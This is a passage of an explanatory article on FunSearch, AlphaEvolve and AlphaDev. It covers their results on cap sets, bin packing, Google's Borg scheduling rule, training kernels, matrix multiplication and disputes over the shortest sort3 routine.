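Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when a problem has a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a part that can be isolated in a skeleton. In 2023, theorem proving was outside its scope because they saw no clear way to give a partial proof a useful score.

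### How fast can cap sets grow?

Mathematicians also want to know how quickly the largest cap set grows with the dimension. If *c* with subscript *n* is the size of the largest cap set in *n* dimensions, the growth rate, or *capacity*, is

$$C = \sup_n c_n^{1/n}$$

Any cap set gives a lower bound on *C*. Joining each vector of one cap set to each vector of another gives a cap set in the combined dimension, and the sizes multiply. Repeating this with the 112-point set in six dimensions shows that *C* is at least 112^(1/6), or about 2.195. FunSearch's record 512-point set in eight dimensions gives a weaker bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.181, so FunSearch's improved bound on *C* came from a different search.

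Hametner and Tyrrell (2026), in *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields*, proved that for any cap set there is another, in some higher dimension, with a better growth rate. Products of a single cap set can therefore never match the growth rate of the largest cap sets.

The better bounds use *admissible sets*, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set of type (*n*, *w*) consists of words of *n* digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Every word has exactly *w* nonzero digits, and no two words have the same set of nonzero positions. Any three different words must also have a position where their digits, in some order, are 0, 1, 2; 0, 0, 1; or 0, 0, 2.

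The words 001, 010 and 100 are a small example. Keeping each 0 and replacing each 1 with either 1 or 2 gives six vectors: 001, 002, 010, 020, 100 and 200. Any three vectors that don't all come from the same word have a position where two have a 0 and the third has a nonzero digit, so they can't add up to zero. Each word produces only two vectors, so no three can come from the same word, and the six vectors form a cap set. The record constructions use the same principle but replace the digits with large sets built from six-dimensional pieces. For a given *n* and *w*, more words give a higher growth rate.

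FunSearch searched for priority functions that build admissible sets greedily, much as it had for cap sets. It first found a full set of type (12, 7), with one word for each of the 792 possible choices of positions. This raised the lower bound on *C* from 2.2180 to 2.2184. As they recount in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers then restricted the search to the much smaller space of sets with the symmetry they had noticed in the code. This led to a full set of type (15, 10), with 3,003 words, and a bound of 2.2194. Larger but incomplete sets raised the bound to 2.2200 and then to 2.2202, the last with a set of type (24, 17) containing 237,984 words.

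Fewer than 1% of the full (12, 7) sets have this symmetry. Yet three of five runs with no symmetry requirement found a full set, and all three sets were symmetric. This supports the argument that searching short programs favours regular objects.

A conventional solver did worse than FunSearch on these problems. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran about a thousand copies of one in parallel, for at least 50 hours each. It reached only type (9, 5) on its own, and (11, 7) with constraints that a mathematician had designed by hand.

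### Which parts of the loop mattered?

To find out, the team removed one part at a time and searched again for the 3,003-word set, with five runs of each version.

| Version | Runs that found the full set |
|---|---|
| Complete FunSearch | 2 of 5 |
| One example program per prompt | 1 of 5 |
| One island | 0 of 5 |
| Starting prompt only, no evolution | 0 of 5 |
| No skeleton | 0 of 5 |
| StarCoder in place of Codey | 0 of 5 |
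| Random edits in place of a language model | 0 of 5 |

With only five runs, the difference between two successes and one could be chance. The average sizes are more informative, and they fell most when the team removed the skeleton or the evolution. StarCoder, a smaller open model, never found the full set but still beat the old bound on *C*. The random edits stopped improving at least 240 words short of the full set, even after more than 50 million programs. The researchers had tuned those edits with knowledge of FunSearch's best solutions.

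The language model was necessary, but the choice of model seems to have mattered less. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model made little use of the problem's context and mainly supplied varied, syntactically correct programs that occasionally contained an interesting idea.

Finding the 3,003-word set took about two million programs. The team estimated that repeating such a run with StarCoder would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on Google's cloud. Mathematicians have since used an open-source version for far less. *Bruhat intervals that are large hypercubes* (2026), a study of a problem about permutations, puts the cost of model calls for all its FunSearch experiments at roughly $10. It also reports that occasional trials of larger models brought no noticeable improvement.

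### Do the records still stand?

As of November 2026, the largest known cap set in eight dimensions still had 512 elements, according to a table in Holden's *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (2026). Nobody has proved that this is the maximum. Finding a cap set of this size again with a newer model would be a weaker achievement because the model may have seen the winning program in training, as *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025) points out.

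Holden beat the nine-dimensional record of 1,082 points with a set of 1,104 points, built in three layers of 512, 80 and 512. Each outer layer is FunSearch's eight-dimensional set in different coordinates.

Later work has also improved FunSearch's lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets. In *X-evolve*, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a similar combination of a language model and evolution to find an admissible set of 1,270,863 words, which raised the bound slightly. Lu (2026) gives the current bound in *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* and credits an intermediate improvement to an announcement by Naslund.

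| Date | Source | Lower bound on *C* |
|---|---|---|
| Before FunSearch | Tyrrell | 2.2180 |
| December 2023 | FunSearch | 2.2202 |
| August 2025 | Zhai and colleagues | 2.2203 |
| September 2026 | Naslund | 2.22175 |
| November 2026 | Lu | 2.2292 |

FunSearch's improvement of 0.0022 was the largest in 20 years, and Lu's bound is higher than FunSearch's by about four times that amount. Lu's construction is built partly from the 512-point set, reduced to seven dimensions. The best upper bound on *C* is about 2.7551, so the true value remains very uncertain.

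### Online bin packing

The earlier example with bins of capacity 10 was *online* bin packing, where the packer must place each item before the next one arrives and can't move it later. In the *offline* version, the packer sees the whole list before placing anything. A program for the online version is a *heuristic*, a rule that usually does well but does not guarantee the best packing.

The two usual heuristics are best fit, which puts an item in the open bin where it leaves the least space, and first fit, which puts it in the earliest opened bin with enough room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin.

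As in the toy example, FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that scores the bins. The best function it found for one group of datasets scores each bin only by the gap left after adding the item. A gap of 2 or less scores 4. The score falls to 0.9 for gaps of 8 or 9, then rises slowly to 0.99 for gaps above 21. The item therefore goes into a bin where it fits very tightly if there is one, and otherwise into a bin with plenty of room left.

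Suppose bins have a capacity of 150 and items of size 80, 100, 35, 50 and 35 arrive in that order. The table shows which bin each heuristic puts each item in and how much room is then left in that bin.

| Item | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | bin 1, 70 left | bin 1, 70 left | bin 1, 70 left |
| 100 | bin 2, 50 left | bin 2, 50 left | bin 2, 50 left |
| 35 | bin 1, 35 left | bin 2, 15 left | bin 1, 35 left |
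| 50 | bin 2, full | bin 1, 20 left | bin 2, full |
| 35 | bin 1, full | bin 3, 115 left | bin 1, full |

Best fit makes its mistake with the first 35, which it puts in bin 2, leaving a gap of 15. FunSearch's function scores that gap at 0.97 and the gap of 35 that the item would leave in bin 1 at 0.99, so it puts the item in bin 1. First fit also uses bin 1, but only because that bin came first. If the 100 arrives before the 80, first fit needs three bins too, while FunSearch's function still needs two.

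### The bin-packing scores

Romera-Paredes and colleagues used two kinds of simulated data. The first follows the OR-Library, a public collection of test problems, with bins of capacity 150 and item sizes drawn uniformly from 20 to 100, so a gap of 15 in a bin is always wasted. FunSearch evolved its heuristics on 20 sequences of 120 items, and the team used 20 sequences of 250 items to choose among the heuristics. The test sets, OR1 to OR4, have 120, 250, 500 and 1,000 items per sequence.

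For the second kind, the bins have a capacity of 100 and the item sizes come from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve with a mean of about 40 here. The team rounded the sizes to whole numbers and capped them at 100. Training used five sequences of 5,000 items. The team excluded heuristics that explicitly used the number of bins, because the final heuristic also had to work on longer sequences.

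Each score below is the percentage by which the number of bins used exceeds a lower bound on the number the best offline packing would need. Lower scores are better.

| Test set | First fit | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR1 | 6.42% | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| OR2 | 6.45% | 6.06% | 4.19% |
| OR3 | 5.74% | 5.37% | 3.11% |
| OR4 | 5.23% | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull, 5,000 items | 4.23% | 3.98% | 0.68% |
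| Weibull, 10,000 items | 4.20% | 3.90% | 0.32% |
| Weibull, 100,000 items | 4.00% | 3.79% | 0.03% |

On OR1 the advantage is small. A sequence of 120 items needs about 50 bins, so FunSearch's heuristic saves roughly one bin in every four sequences. The Weibull results are much stronger. All ten FunSearch runs beat both standard heuristics, with an average excess of 0.44% on the sequences of 10,000 items, though the published 0.32% is better than that average.

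On the Weibull data, FunSearch's percentage excess shrinks as the sequences get longer. Dividing the total size of the items by the bin capacity gives about 2,000, 4,000 and 40,000 bins for the three lengths. FunSearch's excess is about 14, 13 and 12 bins, while best fit's grows from about 80 to about 1,500. The discovered heuristic seems to waste little space beyond what is left in the partly filled bins at the end, regardless of sequence length.

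These tests vary the number of items but keep the same distribution of item sizes as in training, so they don't show how well the heuristics would work on other size distributions.

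## What did AlphaEvolve add, and which of its programs are in use?

FunSearch could evolve only one short Python function, and its evaluator had to score each candidate within 20 minutes on a single processor. Many engineering problems don't fit within these limits. To speed up neural network training, for example, a programmer may have to change several parts of a program together and then run it for hours to see whether the changes helped. AlphaEvolve can search for such changes. Google DeepMind's white paper on AlphaEvolve lists these differences, among others.

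| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Time to score one program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on AI chips if needed |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger language model | none | better results |
| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, scores, instructions and background material |
| Number of scores | one | one or more |

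AlphaEvolve can use slow evaluations because it samples fewer programs. It can spend around 100 hours of computing time on a single candidate, which would be impractical with millions of candidates.

### How AlphaEvolve edits a program

The user supplies a working program, uses special comments to mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes the evaluator. The unmarked code plays the same role as the skeleton in FunSearch. The starting program can be crude, with functions that just return a constant, but it has to run.

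1. AlphaEvolve takes a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A Gemini model replies with a list of edits. Each edit quotes a piece of the existing code exactly and gives the code that should replace it.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator and stores the new program with its scores.

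In one illustration, the program trains an image classifier that is right 86.2% of the time. The model's output describes the network as too small. The new code doubles the number of blocks from three to six and, in a separate function, changes the training method to discourage large weights. FunSearch could have made only one of these changes. The output also includes a short paragraph explaining the changes, but the evaluator scores only the code.

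The evaluator can test candidates in stages, so that only those that do well on small, easy tests go on to tests that need more computation. Scoring programs on several measures can help even when the user cares about only one. Programs that do well on different measures often work in different ways, and Google DeepMind suggests that showing the model this variety leads to more varied proposals. A separate language model can also grade qualities that are hard to compute, such as simplicity. Users can use these grades to push the search towards readable code, although each grade is only a model's estimate.

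AlphaEvolve's database combines FunSearch's islands with ideas from MAP-Elites, an older method that keeps the best program of each kind, not just the best overall.

### Which parts mattered?

Google DeepMind tested this by removing one component at a time. On a search for faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve did worse after each of these changes:

- giving the model the same starting program every time, with no evolution
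- leaving problem-specific background out of the prompt
- allowing changes to only one function instead of the whole file
- using only a small language model
- switching off a feature that lets the model write and evolve its own prompt instructions

The team also tried the first two changes on the *kissing number* problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. Both changes made the results worse.

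The evidence is a set of curves, each averaged over three runs of one version. Both tasks are mathematical searches, so the tests don't show which parts mattered for Google's engineering problems, and the team didn't test staged evaluation or multiple scores separately. Unlike FunSearch, AlphaEvolve benefits from a stronger language model, so it should improve as new models come out.

Other groups have built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems. The comparison didn't give the two systems equal computing power, but it suggests that much of the performance comes from the general method rather than anything particular to Google's code.

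### The Borg scheduling rule

A machine in a data centre can run out of memory while much of its processing power is idle, or the reverse. The leftover capacity is then *stranded*, because no new job can use it. Assigning jobs to machines is therefore a kind of online bin packing in which every item has two sizes, CPU and memory. An early version of AlphaEvolve started from the scoring rule that Borg was using and evolved this one:

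```python
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem

    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

Borg gives preference to the machine with the highest score. The variable names are misleading, since "residual" suggests what will be left over. In fact `cpu_residual` is the share of the machine's free CPU that the job would *take*. Writing *c* for this share and *m* for the same share of memory, the score simplifies to

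$$-\left(c+m+\frac{m}{c}+\frac{c}{m}\right) = -2-(c+m)-\frac{(c-m)^2}{cm}$$

The −2 is the same for every machine, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Of the two remaining penalties, the first, *c* + *m*, grows with the share of the machine's free capacity that the job would use. The second is zero when the job would use equal shares of the free CPU and memory, and grows as the shares move apart. The best machine therefore has plenty of free CPU and memory, in the same proportion as the job's requirements.

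Suppose a job needs 2 CPUs and 4 GB of memory.

| Free capacity | *c* | *m* | First penalty | Second penalty | Total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 6 CPUs, 12 GB |
| 4 CPUs, 8 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 CPUs, 4 GB |
| 2 CPUs, 4 GB | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | nothing |
| 2 CPUs, 16 GB | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 3.5 | 12 GB |

The last machine ranks lowest because the job would strand 12 GB of memory there. But the exact fit ranks only third, behind two emptier machines. This is the opposite of best fit, and of the FunSearch heuristic that gave its top score to very tight fits. A reviewer who noticed this would want to see the rest of Borg's code, because Borg combines this score with other objectives, some of which might favour fuller machines.

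The simpler form makes other properties easy to see:

- The second penalty depends only on the ratio of *c* to *m*. A tiny job with unusual proportions gets the same penalty as a huge one, even though it would barely affect the machine's balance.
- CPU and memory count equally, whichever is scarcer or more expensive.
- If a job requests no CPU or no memory, the function as printed divides by zero. Other code has to prevent this.

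A reviewer can also prove that, for any job, a machine on which one share is more than 2 + √3 (about 3.73) times the other never outranks a machine with equal shares. Neither share exceeds 1 on a machine with room for the job, so a machine with equal shares has a total penalty of at most 2. When one share is more than 2 + √3 times the other, the second penalty alone is greater than 2.

How much capacity the rule saves depends on the mix of jobs, so the algebra doesn't explain it. During the search, a simulator of Google's data centres evaluated candidate rules by replaying historical workloads. The team then tested the rule on more recent workloads that the search had not used, found that it beat the existing rule, and rolled it out to every data centre. Measurements after the rollout agreed with the simulator. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources, which would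 otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind, it had been in production for over a year by May 2025.

Outsiders can check the algebra but have to rely on Google for the 0.7% figure. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it couldn't send a job to a machine without room for it, because Borg applies the rule only to machines it has already found able to run the job.

Google chose this rule over a scheduling policy trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have picked the machines. The Google DeepMind white paper says the code was chosen because it performed better and because a system this important needs the practical advantages of readable code, but it gives no figures for the neural policy. Since the code was both readable and better at the task, we can't tell from this choice how much performance Google would have given up to have a program its engineers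 could read.

### The Gemini training kernel

A *kernel* is a low-level routine written to run fast on a particular kind of chip. One of the kernels used to train Gemini multiplies large matrices by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and the operations around the multiplication. So engineers either search for a good size for each new shape or write a general rule by hand.

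AlphaEvolve evolved such a rule, using the running time on real TPUs, Google's AI chips, as the score. The team collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, used half of the shapes in the search, and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on new ones. With the evolved rule, the kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule. This shortened Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had accounted for about a twentieth of the training time.

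Google DeepMind considers the new kernel correct by construction, because the rule changes how the chip divides up the work, not the mathematical operation it performs. The rule is in production. According to the white paper, AlphaEvolve cut the tuning work from several months to days, though Google DeepMind's announcement from the same week gives the original effort as weeks.

### The attention code

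*Attention* is the operation that lets a language model relate different parts of a text to each other, and FlashAttention is a widely used fast version of it. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate code that a compiler produces when it translates FlashAttention's source code into GPU instructions. People can read this code for debugging, but its designers didn't intend anyone to edit it. The edits made the attention kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster.

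These edits could have changed the results, so they needed a stronger check than the tiling rule did. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. Random tests can miss rare failures, but human experts later confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. Google DeepMind doesn't explain how the experts confirmed this. It reports that the Borg and tiling rules went into production, but doesn't report the same for this code.

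### The TPU circuit

AlphaEvolve also proposed a change to Verilog code that removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the part of a TPU that multiplies matrices. Here the specification was exact, since the new circuit had to behave like the old one. TPU designers confirmed that it did, and Google included the change in an upcoming chip.

Synthesis tools, which turn Verilog into a physical circuit design, later found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Finding the change early can still help designers.

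In Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, its chief scientist Jeff Dean described a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the company's next generation of TPUs. The update doesn't describe the circuit or how anyone checked it. A counterintuitive circuit can still be auditable if engineers can prove that it gives the same outputs as a simpler one, but reading it would be a poor way to find errors.

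### The search for faster matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices, A and B, takes eight multiplications. Strassen's method takes seven. One of the seven is

$$(a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22})$$

and the method adds the result to two entries of the answer. The other six multiplications follow the same pattern: take a weighted sum of entries of A, multiply it by a weighted sum of entries of B, and add the result, with weights, to entries of the answer.

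Finding such a scheme is equivalent to breaking up a *tensor*, which here means a three-dimensional table of numbers. For 4 × 4 matrices, the table *T* measures 16 × 16 × 16. Its entry in position (*i*, *j*, *k*) is 1 if the *i*th entry of A times the *j*th entry of B is part of the *k*th entry of the answer, and 0 otherwise. Each multiplication in a scheme has three lists of 16 weights, *u*, *v* and *w*, and a scheme with *R* multiplications is correct exactly when

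$$T_{ijk}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}u_{ri}\,v_{rj}\,w_{rk}$$

for every *i*, *j* and *k*. Fewer terms in the sum mean fewer multiplications.

The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so a scheme for small matrices also works on larger ones. Strassen's method treats a 4 × 4 matrix as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, which takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. Reducing this to 48 requires 2,304 weights that satisfy 4,096 equations.

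A standard approach to finding a matrix multiplication scheme starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve began with a simple program that does this and evolved the program itself. The evaluator ran each candidate program on several matrix sizes from several random starting points. It scored the program on the smallest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. Before checking a scheme, the evaluator rounded the weights to whole or half numbers, so approximate solutions didn't count.

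The program that found the 48-multiplication scheme came after 15 rounds of changes. It adds random noise to escape dead ends, discourages large weights, and gradually pulls the weights towards whole and half numbers. The published code also has some oddities. Two consecutive comments contradict each other, the first calling for smaller starting weights and the second for slightly larger ones, while the code multiplies their scale by 0.2. The penalty for straying from half numbers uses only the smaller of the errors in a weight's real and imaginary parts, so it is zero for 0.5 + 0.3i.

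None of this affects the validity of the scheme that the program found, because anyone can check it against the 4,096 equations.

Google DeepMind presented the scheme as the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm for 4 × 4 complex matrices in 56 years. The company's earlier system AlphaTensor had found a 47-multiplication scheme, but that scheme works only in arithmetic modulo 2. The new scheme also works for real matrices, though its intermediate steps use complex numbers. The number of operations grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.792 when the scheme is applied recursively to *n* × *n* matrices, compared with 2.807 for Strassen's algorithm.

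The team tested AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. AlphaEvolve beat the best result known to the team in 14 cases, matched it in 38 and fell short in two. Human ideas in the starting program improved some of the results, but the 4 × 4 result came from a simple starting program.

Google DeepMind also used evolved search programs for many of the more than 50 other mathematical problems it tried. Each program typically had a fixed time limit, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far. Early programs made large gains from a random start, and later ones made fine adjustments. The last program might therefore be unable to find the final construction by itself, so reproducing the search requires the whole sequence of programs.

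### The matrix-multiplication exponent

The minimum number of operations needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power ω, where ω is called the *exponent* of matrix multiplication. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best known upper bound on ω from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*.

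Earlier researchers had reduced the task to an optimisation problem in which every valid solution proves an upper bound on ω. Dupont and colleagues first rewrote the problem so that AI chips could handle a version with about 7 million adjustable numbers instead of 25,000. The rewrite and a new optimisation method together achieved about 60% of the improvement. AlphaEvolve then achieved the other 40% by evolving the optimisation program, with each candidate running for about five hours on one GPU.

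The proof doesn't depend on the evolved program. The team rounded the solution to exact fractions, repeated the calculation in exact arithmetic, and rounded every logarithm in the direction that could only weaken the bound. A mistake in the optimisation program could have made the bound worse but not false.

The improvement is similar in size to other recent ones. For matrices with a million rows, it would save only about 0.2% of the operations, even ignoring the enormous overheads of such methods. Dupont and colleagues wrote that larger gains would probably require new mathematical ideas. These came within about two months, when OpenAI proved in October that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. Its proof didn't construct the algorithms, but *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*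 (Pass, 2026) soon gave explicit ones. Pass notes that his algorithm is "galactic", meaning that its constants are too large for anyone to use it on real matrices.

On 24 November, OpenAI released a 111-page preprint claiming that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. A computer has checked part of the proof, according to Maier (2026) in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. If the whole proof holds, no future search can lower the exponent. OpenAI's work relies on mathematical argument rather than evolving a program against a score, and it does not settle how few multiplications a small case like 4 × 4 needs.

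### AlphaEvolve in 2026

Google Cloud began offering AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025, *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*) and opened it to all customers on 9 July 2026. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* now lists FunSearch as "legacy" and advises against using AlphaEvolve for problems such as linear programming, where existing algorithms give exact answers.

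*Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes a service in which customers supply a starting program and an evaluator. Google's service sends back modified programs, and the customer's own computers run them and return the scores. Customers are therefore responsible for the tests that determine which programs are kept, and for any further checks before they use one.

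The announcement includes many customer results. FM Logistic reports that its warehouse routes became 10.4% more efficient. The software company JetBrains reports that its programming tools became 15% to 20% faster, and one of its directors says that "Engineers still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". Coolblue, a retailer, cut its demand-forecasting error by more than 5% after about 200 iterations. The company designed the score to penalise forecasts that were too low, because those leave it short of stock.

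Customers describe the code differently. The quantum-computing company qBraid says that AlphaEvolve returned something "we could read, verify, and understand". The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of a machine-learning training pipeline after trying nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, and reports "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried". Both accounts are testimonials in a product announcement that gives little detail about how the customers checked the programs. Klarna's pipeline also trains a neural network, which must be assessed separately, as in the power-grid case.

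In its May 2026 update, Google DeepMind reports more uses of AlphaEvolve within Google. AlphaEvolve improved the rules that Spanner, Google's distributed database, uses to reorganise stored data, which cut the extra data written to storage by 20%. It also took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently used data. The mathematician Terence Tao describes using tools like AlphaEvolve to look for counterexamples to possible inequalities before trying to prove them.

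Setting up a search can be quick or very slow. In 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that most of its mathematical experiments took hours to set up. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't stated and scores that led to valid solutions. A mathematician who wants the largest set with a given property can write down the score immediately, but an engineer may notice a missing requirement only when a high-scoring program violates it. InfoQ (2026) warns that the search will exploit anything the evaluator doesn't measure, for example by producing fast code that is subtly wrong. Some newer work adds formal verification as a stricter check, as in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026).

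## How new were the results?

A program can be new in several ways. It can get a better *score* than any earlier program, for example by using fewer instructions or fewer bins. It can contain a new *technique* that people can use on other problems. Or it can offer a new *insight* into why something works. Herrmann and Pallez set a demanding standard for insight. They look for an idea that explains why a method works, that people can discuss without the generated code, and that can help them design methods for other settings.

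Many disputes over these systems start when somebody presents a better score as a technique or an insight. The scores also need careful interpretation, since a record means more if capable people had already tried to beat the old one.

### Is 17 the shortest possible sort3?

In their paper, Mankowitz and colleagues wrote of "hitherto unknown routines", and Mankowitz and Michi's announcement has the heading "New algorithms will transform the foundations of computing". The paper also makes the more precise claim that a brute-force search of roughly 10³² programs proved that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3".

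The following month, Neri (2023), in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, published two shorter ones. One has 14 instructions and contains a loop. In Python, it does this:

```python
while True:
    if b < a:
        a, b = b, a
    if c >= b:
        break
    b, c = c, b
```

On the input 3, 2, 1, the first pass swaps the 3 and the 2, then swaps the 3 and the 1, which gives 2, 1, 3. The second pass swaps the 2 and the 1 and ends the loop. The loop never makes a third pass, because the largest number is already in last place by then.

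A loop makes a program shorter because the processor can run the same instructions twice. This program executes 10 instructions if the last number is already the largest, and 20 otherwise. For three different numbers in random order, the average is about 16.7, slightly below AlphaDev's 17. The loop also reintroduces the conditional jump that branchless code is meant to avoid.

Neri's other program has 15 instructions and no jumps. It turns the answers to three comparisons into one number,

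$$i=-4\,[b<a]+2\,[c<b]+[c<a]$$

where each bracket is 1 if the comparison is true and 0 if it is false. It then looks up the final position of each element in a table. For the input 2, 3, 1, only the last two comparisons are true, so *i* is 3, and the table sends the 2 to the middle, the 3 to the end and the 1 to the start. The table has 24 entries. Six are fillers for combinations of answers that can't occur, such as a ≤ b and b ≤ c but c < a.

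As printed, the 15-instruction program has a bug. It accepts signed integers, but the instructions that collect the comparison results use the processor's carry flag, which is set as if the numbers were unsigned. A negative number is therefore treated as a very large positive one, and the input −1, 0, 1 comes out as 0, 1, −1. The program works when all three numbers have the same sign, so testing every ordering would reveal the bug only if the test numbers included both negative and non-negative values.

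*Faster Sorting Beyond DeepMind's AlphaDev* (2023), a technical report from the software company mimicry, uses a similar table and handles unsigned and signed numbers separately. Its unsigned routine has 14 instructions. The signed version has 17, the same as AlphaDev's, because it has to shift the numbers into the unsigned range before comparing them.

| sort3 program | Instructions | Needs, besides moves, comparisons and conditional moves |
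|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sorting network | 18 | nothing |
| AlphaDev | 17 | nothing |
| Neri, loop | 14 | jumps |
| Neri, table | 15 | arithmetic and a lookup table |
| mimicry, unsigned | 14 | arithmetic and a lookup table |
| mimicry, signed | 17 | arithmetic and a lookup table |
| mimicry, vector | 9 | vector instructions and a lookup table |

So the claim is false as written, but none of the shorter programs was in AlphaDev's search space for sort3. AlphaDev could use jumps in its variable-length sorts, but fixed-length ones such as sort3 were branchless. It also had no lookup tables and no instructions that add a comparison's result to a running total. Neri anticipated the reply that the claim referred only to branchless code and offered the 15-instruction program as a counterexample, so the claim also has to specify which instructions are allowed.

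*Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (Ullrich and Hack, 2024) covers programs that use only moves, comparisons and two kinds of conditional move, with one register for each number and one spare. Its search builds programs one instruction at a time and runs each partial program on all six orderings of 1, 2, 3. It drops a program as soon as one of the numbers has disappeared from every register, and treats programs with identical effects as one. The shortest correct programs have 11 instructions. Loading and storing three numbers takes another six, so the minimum under these restrictions is 17.

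There are 5,602 such programs, although many differ only in the order of their instructions or the names of their registers. AlphaDev found one of the shortest. A shorter program would need a wider choice of instructions or fewer loads and stores, and Ullrich and Hack take the latter to be impossible.

They also proved that sorting four numbers takes at least 20 instructions, not counting loads and stores, which AlphaDev's makers had not tried to prove. A two-week exhaustive search found no correct program of 19. Adding the eight loads and stores gives 28 instructions, the length of both AlphaDev's sort4 and the ordinary sorting network. AlphaDev had failed to shorten sort4 because no shorter program exists under these rules.

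For sorting five numbers, Ullrich and Hack estimate a minimum of about 33 instructions, or 43 with loads and stores, but AlphaDev's shortest sort5 has 42. Either the estimate is one too high or AlphaDev's program saves an instruction on loading or storing.

### Shorter and faster are different claims

Neri also wrote a C++ version of sort3 that follows the ordinary sorting network. Recent compilers translate it into 18 instructions. Despite the extra instruction, it ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's 17-instruction program across several processors and compilers. Neri says the code is so simple that somebody had very likely written it before.

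The comparison may understate AlphaDev's speed, because the compiler was free to rearrange Neri's C++ but had to keep AlphaDev's assembly in its published order, which is not necessarily the fastest. AlphaDev's sort5 ran faster when Ullrich and Hack moved all its loads to the beginning and all its stores to the end. Neri also didn't test the C++ translation that libc++ uses.

Ullrich and Hack timed several of the rival programs, both alone and as the last step of two standard methods for sorting longer lists. The table gives their times in milliseconds, using the fastest program in each test for Neri and for mimicry.

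| sort3 program | Alone | In quicksort | In mergesort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest enumerated program | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| Slowest enumerated program | 10.9 | 982 | 1,595 |
| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| mimicry | 8.0 | 782 | 1,327 |
| Handwritten code with swaps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |

Judging by its instruction counts, the Neri program in the first column is the simple C++ version. Here it was slower than AlphaDev's program, whereas Neri had found it faster. AlphaDev's program did well in all three tests but wasn't the fastest in any of them, and the ordinary handwritten code beat it in two. These margins are only a few percent, and they change with the processor and compiler.

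The enumerated programs all have the same minimal length, but when run alone, the slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest, so length doesn't help in choosing among them. AlphaDev's developers had found a perfect correlation between length and running time for sort3, but they were comparing programs of different lengths.

Using a different kind of instruction gave a larger speedup than deleting the `mov`. x86 processors have instructions that compute the smaller or larger of two numbers directly, using a separate set of registers. When Ullrich and Hack wrote the ordinary three-comparator network with these instructions, it took 5.29 milliseconds, compared with 5.80 milliseconds for the fastest program using conditional moves.

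mimicry changed the approach to sorting itself. Its routines first work out where every element belongs and then move them all, whereas a sorting network exchanges pairs. The company reports that its vector version of sort4 runs 43% to 69% faster than AlphaDev's. Ullrich and Hack's tests support the ranking but give a smaller advantage, with 8.8 milliseconds for mimicry and 10.4 for AlphaDev, and inside quicksort mimicry's version was slightly slower. mimicry credits its engineers with the approach and its software with finding the instructions. It also points out that AlphaDev's instruction set ruled the approach out from the start.

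### What did AlphaDev add to earlier work?

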